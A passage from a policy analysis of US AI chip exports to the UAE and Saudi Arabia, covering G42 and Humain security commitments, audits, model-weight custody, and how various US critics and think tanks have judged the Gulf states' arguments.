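Both states have made promises that may be strict, but outsiders cannot read the terms. These include the conditions on their November 2025 chip purchases, Humain's guarantees to American officials and G42's agreement with Microsoft.

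The hosts are only partly to blame for the secrecy. American law generally keeps information about export licences confidential, and the Middle East Institute addressed its call for publication to the Commerce Department rather than to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. Some details, such as camera locations and guard shifts, should stay secret anyway because they would help intruders.

But other terms would be safe to publish, such as how often an outside auditor visits, whether Chinese companies may rent the chips, and how quickly the company must report a break-in. G42 and Humain could presumably summarise these, but neither has. As the 2021 quarrel over the wording of the Huawei promise showed, when a text is secret and ambiguous, each government can believe the other has broken its word, and no outsider can tell who is right.

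### Safeguards beyond the current deals

The UAE has promised independent audits but has not named an auditor or published a result. Humain has made no comparable public promise.

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has publicly promised never to force an operator to hand over a foreign customer's model or data. That would be a more useful limit on government access than banning the government from using the chips at all, which is unrealistic because ministries are natural customers and the July rule makes Emirati agencies approved buyers. Saudi Arabia's draft law on data embassies comes closest to such a promise, but it is not in force and has a national security exception. The two states could fairly reply that Washington makes no such promise either, given the reach of the Cloud Act.

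The UAE is further along on location checks, which are part of G42's planned monitoring system. Saudi Arabia has announced nothing similar. The Gulf states may not need to promise these checks, because the US government can make chip sellers responsible for them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad.

Neither state has offered to limit the training of frontier (most capable) models on its soil. G42's monitoring might detect such training, but the company has not promised to prevent it. Both states have wanted to build their own models. Just Security says the chips they sought could let G42 and Humain train frontier models and become "true AI superpowers". It also notes that even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise using AI over training new models, and the Emirati AI minister was describing a measured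 expansion. Both states would therefore give up less by accepting a limit now than they would have in 2025.

Such a limit would be awkward for Washington as well. xAI plans to train future versions of Grok in Saudi Arabia, so a ban on all frontier training would hit an American company, while a ban on Gulf companies alone would leave the Gulf states hosting work that their own companies could not do. The Biden administration's abandoned chip rule would instead have required the American cloud companies with the broadest permissions to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside a group of close allies. This would have limited the Gulf's share without requiring anything of the Gulf states.

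Keeping American labs' weights only in US-operated data halls would do more for model security than almost anything else on this list. No such promise is public, and Microsoft's plan to give G42 weights suggests the opposite. The promise would also cost G42 and Humain business in their own data halls. But the labs don't need it, because OpenAI or Anthropic can decide for itself where to store its weights, and its main difficulty would be turning down a rich customer.

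Neither state's public commitments include penalties agreed in advance, though Humain at least still faces penalties if it breaks its licence conditions. A published scale of penalties might, for example, pause deliveries after a late report and end the licence exemption if chips went missing. Both states have some reason to want such a scale, because it would also protect them from a future US president who cut off their chips over an unrelated quarrel.

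### Where each commitment stands

"No known request" in the table means there is no public sign that American officials asked for the commitment. They may have asked in private.

| Commitment | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| American limits on using F-35s | Refused in 2021. Position unchanged in 2024. | Unknown. Terms of the planned sale are not public. |
| Huawei out of national telecom networks | Asked for in 2021, with a four-year deadline. Not given. | Not promised. Unclear whether Washington asked. |
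| No Huawei hardware in the main AI company | Made by G42, which says it has removed its Chinese hardware | Made by Humain, for future purchases |
| General break with China | Not promised. No known request. | Not promised. No known request. |
| Meetings with House China committee staff, July 2024 | Asked for and not given. The embassy blamed a miscommunication. | Given |
| Security terms for American chips | Given but unpublished | Given but unpublished |
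| Independent audits | Promised. Auditors and results unpublished. | No public promise. No known request. |
| No forced access by the host government to customers' models | Not promised. No known request. | Not promised. A draft law would give partial protection. |
| Location checks on chips | Planned by G42. Unclear whether they are running. | No public promise. No known request. |
| Limits on training frontier models locally | Not promised. No known request. | Not promised. No known request. |
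| American labs' weights only in US-operated halls | Not promised. No known request. | Not promised. No known request. |
| Penalties for breach agreed in advance | None public. No known request. | None public beyond those for breaking licence conditions |

### Why the hosts hold back

Sovereignty is the reason Emirati officials give most directly. They cited it in objecting to the F-35 terms in 2021 and raised it again in the AI working group in March 2026. It can be an excuse for a good deal of simple reluctance, but the concern is also real. A state that runs its hospitals, courts and army on AI would be taking a serious risk if a foreign government could see all of that work or switch it off.

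The other main reason is commercial freedom. In 2021 Al Mubarak said the UAE needed to "test and experiment with technologies with everyone" before deciding what was most useful, safe and commercial. G42 has since accepted far more restrictions than that approach would suggest, but every further promise that binds only G42 or Humain helps their less strict competitors, about whom a G42 executive complained to CSIS.

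American officials could partly answer both objections with the single worldwide standard that the same executive wanted. But this might not be enough, because the UAE walked away from the F-35 talks even though Kirby said the American terms were the same for every buyer.

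## Which arguments have persuaded US critics?

Two of the Gulf arguments have at least partly persuaded some American critics. One is that G42 removed Huawei equipment, and the other is that Microsoft controls its own data halls. Together they won over the Biden administration, which allowed advanced chips into a Microsoft-operated hall in the UAE. Some analysts who distrust the UAE's wider plans also accept that kind of project. The arguments about investment and the military partnership have been much less persuasive. American officials cite both as reasons to sell chips to the UAE, but the most prominent of those officials already wanted to sell.

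### Officials who wanted to sell anyway

In December 2025, a supporter of chip controls on China wrote that "the tide in Washington has clearly turned" with the AI agreement of that May. The article, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), followed a trip that the Middle East Institute organised and the Emirati embassy sponsored. It is right that policy changed, but this was mainly because a new president had taken office, and his senior officials didn't need much persuading.

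David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued in May 2025 that the country that built its network of partners fastest would win the AI competition, according to Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia*. That is a reason to sell chips to almost any friendly country, whatever it has done about Huawei. Howard Lutnick delayed the UAE's licences later that year, apparently to bargain over investment rather than because he distrusted the UAE. Jacob Helberg of the State Department has openly favoured exports.

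Others in the government were less keen. Just Security reports that concerns across the bureaucracy slowed the exports, and that the State Department hinted at continuing worries about sending sensitive technology to the UAE. It is unclear whether the doubters were persuaded or overruled.

In July 2026, BIS exempted approved Emirati buyers from chip licence requirements. The reasons it gave, as listed by Baker McKenzie (2026), closely resembled the UAE's own case: military partnership, export controls and commercial ties. The Emirati arguments therefore gave officials a way to justify the decision in public, which is valuable to the UAE. But this resemblance doesn't show that the arguments changed anyone's mind.

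### Biden's officials

The Biden administration is the clearest case of a critic being persuaded, because it eased its stance after G42 made concessions. It had considered putting G42 on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). It also kept Microsoft from investing in G42 until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment, according to FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025). White House adviser Tarun Chhabra then welcomed the Microsoft deal, and in September 2024 the government approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE.

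The Biden administration's acceptance was narrow. The chips went to Microsoft rather than G42, with restrictions on who could use them. According to Invezz, the rule that Biden's officials issued in January 2025 would have let a company like G42 buy only about a quarter of the chips that Trump's officials were discussing for it that May. Biden also named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in the same month that his administration approved the Microsoft chips, but he kept the licence requirement, evidently because he didn't think a military partnership could replace checks on chips.

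Chris McGuire, who worked on chip export controls in Biden's White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, attacked the July 2026 rule on the day it appeared. Eastland and King report in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that he warned of "enormous national security risks" and called the UAE a future "backdoor for China". He did accept one Gulf claim, that the UAE can build on an enormous scale. He was worried partly because he expected the country to become one of the world's most important AI computing hubs.

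McGuire's position is compatible with the Biden administration's 2024 decision, since a person could reasonably support that decision and oppose the July rule. The 2024 decision put licensed chips in an American company's data hall, while the July rule lets G42 and the Emirati government buy their own chips without licences.

### John Moolenaar's conditions

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, has moved further in public than any other prominent critic. He co-signed the July 2024 letter about G42's Chinese ties. When news of Trump's much larger deal emerged in May 2025, he said, "Deals like this require scrutiny and verifiable guardrails." The next month he wrote to Lutnick that he supported the administration's AI diplomacy (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

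In the letter, the chairman praises Trump but does not credit G42 or the UAE with changing his mind. As a Republican, he had an obvious reason to prefer a Republican president's deal to a Democrat's. He still objected to the Chinese holdings that G42's old investment fund had passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm.

But Moolenaar did set out what would satisfy him, in eight recommendations, which makes him more useful to the Gulf states than a critic who only objects. The UAE or G42 has gone some way towards four of them:

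- He wanted rich partners to invest in American infrastructure "dollar-for-dollar". The UAE has promised to back American data centres at least as large as its own.
- He wanted chips to report which city or state they are in. G42 plans to track the location of its chips.
- He wanted Chinese equipment and Chinese nationals kept out of the data centres. G42 says it does both in its own halls.
- He wanted strict physical, cyber and staff security. G42 has its Regulated Technology Environment, though the July rule doesn't require it.

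The other four ask for more. Moolenaar wanted American cloud companies to keep at least 51 percent of their advanced computing in the United States. He also wanted to bar any country without a US defence treaty from hosting more than 10 percent of the world's computing for training frontier models. These limits resemble the ones in Biden's chip rule, which the Trump administration had abandoned a month earlier. He wanted agreements to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips, since each generation of chips is more powerful than the last, but the July rule limits neither.

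He asked that all frontier training take place in the United States, with the weights remaining "physically and legally under U.S. control". The requirement conflicts with xAI's plan to train future versions of Grok in Saudi Arabia. It is less clear whether it would stop OpenAI from running a finished model in Abu Dhabi, because an American company could physically control the weights there, but the building would be on Emirati soil.

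Finally, he wanted partners to "choose sides" by refusing Chinese bases and military agreements, adopting export controls equivalent to America's and screening investments. He wanted all Emirati funds and private investors to stay out of China's AI and chip industries. The UAE has not publicly agreed to anything so broad.

G42 could make most of its changes itself, inside its own data centres. Washington would largely have to impose the limits on computing and training, so the UAE could not meet those demands by behaving better. The UAE could meet the demand to choose sides without waiting for Washington, but doing so would be very expensive because China is its largest trading partner.

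Moolenaar doesn't think American operation is enough either. He wrote that even American-owned data centres overseas needed protection from compromise. In June 2026 he and a Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, proposed a bill to help cloud companies flag and report suspicious customers, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). He said at the time that China was trying to get "backdoor access to U.S. data centers". If American companies can't reliably spot Chinese customers at home, having them in Abu Dhabi only partly addresses the concern.

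### Democrats in Congress

Democrats in Congress have conceded the least. In August 2026 Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, two senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Lutnick about the July rule. They complained that his department had shown no evidence that the UAE had "fully cut off AI and technology cooperation with China", and they doubted that G42 and other Emirati companies had adequate safeguards against diversion (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

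Their test is stricter than any the UAE says it has passed. Emirati officials claim to have separated from China in AI, but not in technology as a whole, and e& still works with Huawei. The letter also wrongly implies that the UAE, a longtime buyer of American weapons, had been under an American arms embargo. But the main complaint has some merit, because none of the reasons Baker McKenzie lists for the rule is a change in Emirati dealings with China.

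The two Democrats asked for evidence that could change their minds. They asked which changes in Emirati conduct had convinced the department, and whether the Departments of State, Energy and Defense had agreed. They also requested the text of any agreements with the UAE on diversion. Publishing any such agreements would probably persuade them more than another official calling G42's controls a gold standard.

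Senator Elizabeth Warren has been harder to persuade. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she called the July rule a "corrupt deal" and cited reported concerns about chips being diverted to China. The release groups the UAE with China among "countries of concern". It does not discuss the UAE's part in the war with Iran or G42's removal of Chinese equipment.

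Much of Warren's objection concerns the Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Better controls at G42 can't address that part of her objection. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks also wrote that the stake heightened their concerns. Emirati officials present investment in the United States as a reason for trust, but the best-known Emirati investment has made these Democrats less trusting.

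Democratic critics' suspicion of the chip sales isn't purely partisan. Elizabeth Warren has worked on chip bills with Republican senators, including Tom Cotton and Jim Banks.

### Analysts and defenders outside government

The CSIS researchers who visited the UAE in late 2024 advised Washington to "proceed with caution". They thought the United States could support Microsoft-led projects while being careful about endorsing the UAE's broader AI ambitions. G42 then wanted 10 to 100 times as much data-centre capacity as its agreement with Microsoft covered, so the researchers were comfortable with only a small part of what it wanted.

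These critics accepted that the UAE was serious about AI, but questioned whether normal commercial security in the UAE or Saudi Arabia would be enough against hackers working for a government. They also found it odd that China, which has retaliated against other countries for similar steps, did not complain publicly when G42 removed its Chinese hardware, and raised the possibility of a quiet understanding. This is speculative, because Beijing may have wanted to protect the rest of a large trading relationship. Emirati work with China on drones and other military technology is a more solid reason for doubt, and it weakens the security-partnership argument in particular.

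Chavez, writing for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in October 2025, was more favourable. He thought G42's break with China showed "serious intent", but he also thought any overseas data centre carried some risk of leaking chips or weights, which Washington would have to manage. He would give faster access to countries with close defence ties, especially those that also have strong legal institutions and a good record of compliance.

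One of his concerns was what he calls "drift". Suppose Washington licenses 100,000 chips for one site. The operator adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building. Each step looks minor and seems to comply with the rules, but the site ends up much larger than anything American officials reviewed. The July 2026 rule makes drift easier for G42, which no longer has to ask before each purchase.

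FDD was the least satisfied. After the report that G42 technology had reached China's military through Huawei, it urged the administration to consider suspending transfers to the UAE and revoking existing licences. G42 has called the report false and defamatory, according to Il Foglio. FDD wanted Washington to give priority to close allies and to partners with a strong record of cooperating on economic security. It also pointed to Iranian shadow banking in the UAE, which helps Iran evade sanctions. FDD made these criticisms four months before the UAE helped fight Iran, so it might judge the partnership differently now.

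A Just Security article written with knowledge of the UAE's part in the war still opposed the July rule. It conceded that there is "still a case for U.S.-Gulf AI ties", because the Gulf has cheap energy and will probably keep investing. It also said that making G42 a mostly American-owned company would give Washington more oversight, but that Washington had asked for very little in return for the rule.

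The Middle East Institute is the most prominent defender among these think tanks. In January 2026 its senior fellow Mohammed Soliman called both Gulf states "trusted hubs" for computing, but he was arguing for sales and did not say he had changed his mind. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the American chip company Cerebras, praised the July rule and called the UAE "an exceptional ally", according to Eastland and King. His support is weak evidence that the Gulf states' arguments persuaded him, because G42 has invested in Cerebras and has sought to buy its chips.

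### How each argument has fared

The table covers the UAE, which most of these critics were writing about. "Accepted in part" means a critic treats the argument as helpful but not enough. "Not addressed" means the argument does not come up in the statements and studies described above. For example, the three Democrats attack the World Liberty stake but do not address the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge.

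| Critic | Chinese hardware given up | Investment in the United States | Security partnership | American operation and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration, 2024 | Accepted in part | Not addressed | Accepted in part | Accepted |
| McGuire, 2026 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Rejected |
| Moolenaar, 2025 | Accepted in part | Accepted in part | Not addressed | Accepted in part |
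| Warren, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, 2026 | Rejected | Not addressed | Not addressed | Rejected |
| CSIS | Accepted in part | Not addressed | Rejected | Accepted in part |
| Chavez, 2025 | Accepted in part | Accepted in part | Accepted in part | Accepted in part |
| FDD, 2025 | Rejected | Not addressed | Rejected | Not addressed |
| Just Security, 2026 | Not addressed | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted in part |

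McGuire and the Democrats were reacting to a rule that lets G42 own chips without a licence. Their rejections in the last column concern Emirati safeguards, and they might accept a data hall that Microsoft runs. Moolenaar and Chavez accept that investment benefits the United States, but that doesn't mean they see it as proof that chips will be safe. Chavez also warns that Gulf money could shift American companies and policy towards Gulf priorities.

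### An objection that better security can't answer

McGuire's most important objection to the July rule would apply even if the UAE kept every promise and no chip went missing, nobody copied a model and no Chinese company rented a machine. The chips would still be in Abu Dhabi rather than the United States. He said the rule would "exacerbate the already extreme supply shortage for AI chips in the US" and slow building there.

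TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has warned that the chip shortage has no immediate solution, according to Il Foglio. As long as production can't grow quickly, each chip sent to the Gulf is one fewer for American data centres. The UAE's reported quota, about a gigawatt of computing a year, is large enough to affect American supply.

Warren and Banks have proposed making chip companies offer their advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to countries of concern. The Senate passed an early version in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The White House and the chip industry have strongly opposed bills that would tighten limits on chip exports.

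The shortage objection is weaker if American data centres lack electricity rather than chips, because chips are no use without power. CSIS warned that the United States could lose its lead unless it expanded its energy and AI infrastructure quickly or drew other countries towards its technology. American companies would also get 80 percent of the reported Emirati quota, and would presumably send those chips wherever they could use them soonest. The objection therefore applies best to chips that G42 buys for itself. The UAE's promise to match its data centres with American ones doesn't ease the shortage, since the matching data centres need chips too.

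The other half of the objection is that a government gains influence by hosting a large share of the world's AI computing, because it can favour some customers over others and bargain with companies that depend on it. McGuire sees the UAE becoming the first real competitor to the United States and its cloud companies, according to Il Foglio. Just Security argues that control over compute may become one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and that the administration has given it away. Moolenaar wanted to stop partners from becoming "independent centers of frontier AI development", which is close to what G42 and Humain have hoped to be.

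Defenders of the sales reply that refusing to sell to the Gulf would send its buyers to China. Chavez thinks ceding these markets would erode American leadership, and notes that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu don't wait for Washington to decide. Microsoft and Nvidia used the same argument against Biden's export rules, according to Combs. The Middle East Institute adds that the United States can outscale China only by counting partner countries' computing as well as its own.

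This is a good argument against a complete ban, but few critics want one. CSIS would support Microsoft's projects, Moolenaar wants limits, and Warren wants American buyers served first. FDD comes closest to a ban, proposing a suspension. China also could not match the American package of chips, models and cloud services at scale when CSIS wrote, though Chavez warns that the gap may be closing.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the Emirati ambassador's claim that his country is "not hedging", because if the UAE would turn to China as soon as Washington refused it, it is still hedging. The Middle East Institute's calculation holds only if computing that G42 or Humain owns would serve American interests in a crisis, which the critics doubt.

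Congress or the Commerce Department could meet the objection by capping the Gulf's share or putting American buyers first. The July rule does neither.

### Saudi Arabia gets less attention

Moolenaar's 2025 letter, Warren's statement on the July rule and the August letter from Kamlager-Dove and Meeks don't mention Saudi Arabia. The kingdom hasn't received a licence exemption, Humain had no Chinese equipment to remove, and no Saudi investor is known to have bought a stake like Tahnoon's in World Liberty. The lack of criticism probably reflects these facts more than any greater trust in Riyadh.

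Chavez compared the two countries and was more worried about the Saudi projects. In October 2025 he found no public security agreement between Amazon and Humain like the one between Microsoft and G42, and no framework between the American and Saudi governments like the one covering Stargate UAE. He thought Humain's data centres with Nvidia had a higher risk of diverging from American interests, because Humain would own and run them. The US-Saudi AI memorandum of November 2025 added no specific public security terms.

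He expected the licences for both countries to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to give the United States inspection rights. If Humain's licence includes those terms, they would address much of his concern, and Saudi Arabia would benefit from publishing them.

Some earlier proposals in Congress would have been harder on Saudi Arabia. Axios (2025) reported in January that lawmakers wanted to restrict access to the weights of powerful closed models for any country hosting Huawei's cloud infrastructure. Huawei has a cloud region in Riyadh, so Humain's own promise about Huawei equipment would not have met that condition.

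### What the new Congress plans to examine

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on January 3, 2027. Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove intends to investigate the UAE chip approvals as chair of the House subcommittee that oversees export controls (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal*, 2026). An aide to Warren told CNBC that her planned agenda for the Senate Banking Committee includes AI exports (EconoTimes, *Warren's Proposed Banking Agenda Targets Costs and Tech Oversight*, 2026).

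Robert Garcia, the incoming chairman of the House Oversight Committee, has told Donald Trump Jr. to keep records about World Liberty and the family's foreign relationships, according to *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats* (Stevenson, 2026). Democratic leaders also plan to examine Nvidia's compliance with export controls. The White House and World Liberty deny any conflict of interest, according to *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (International Business Times UK, 2026).
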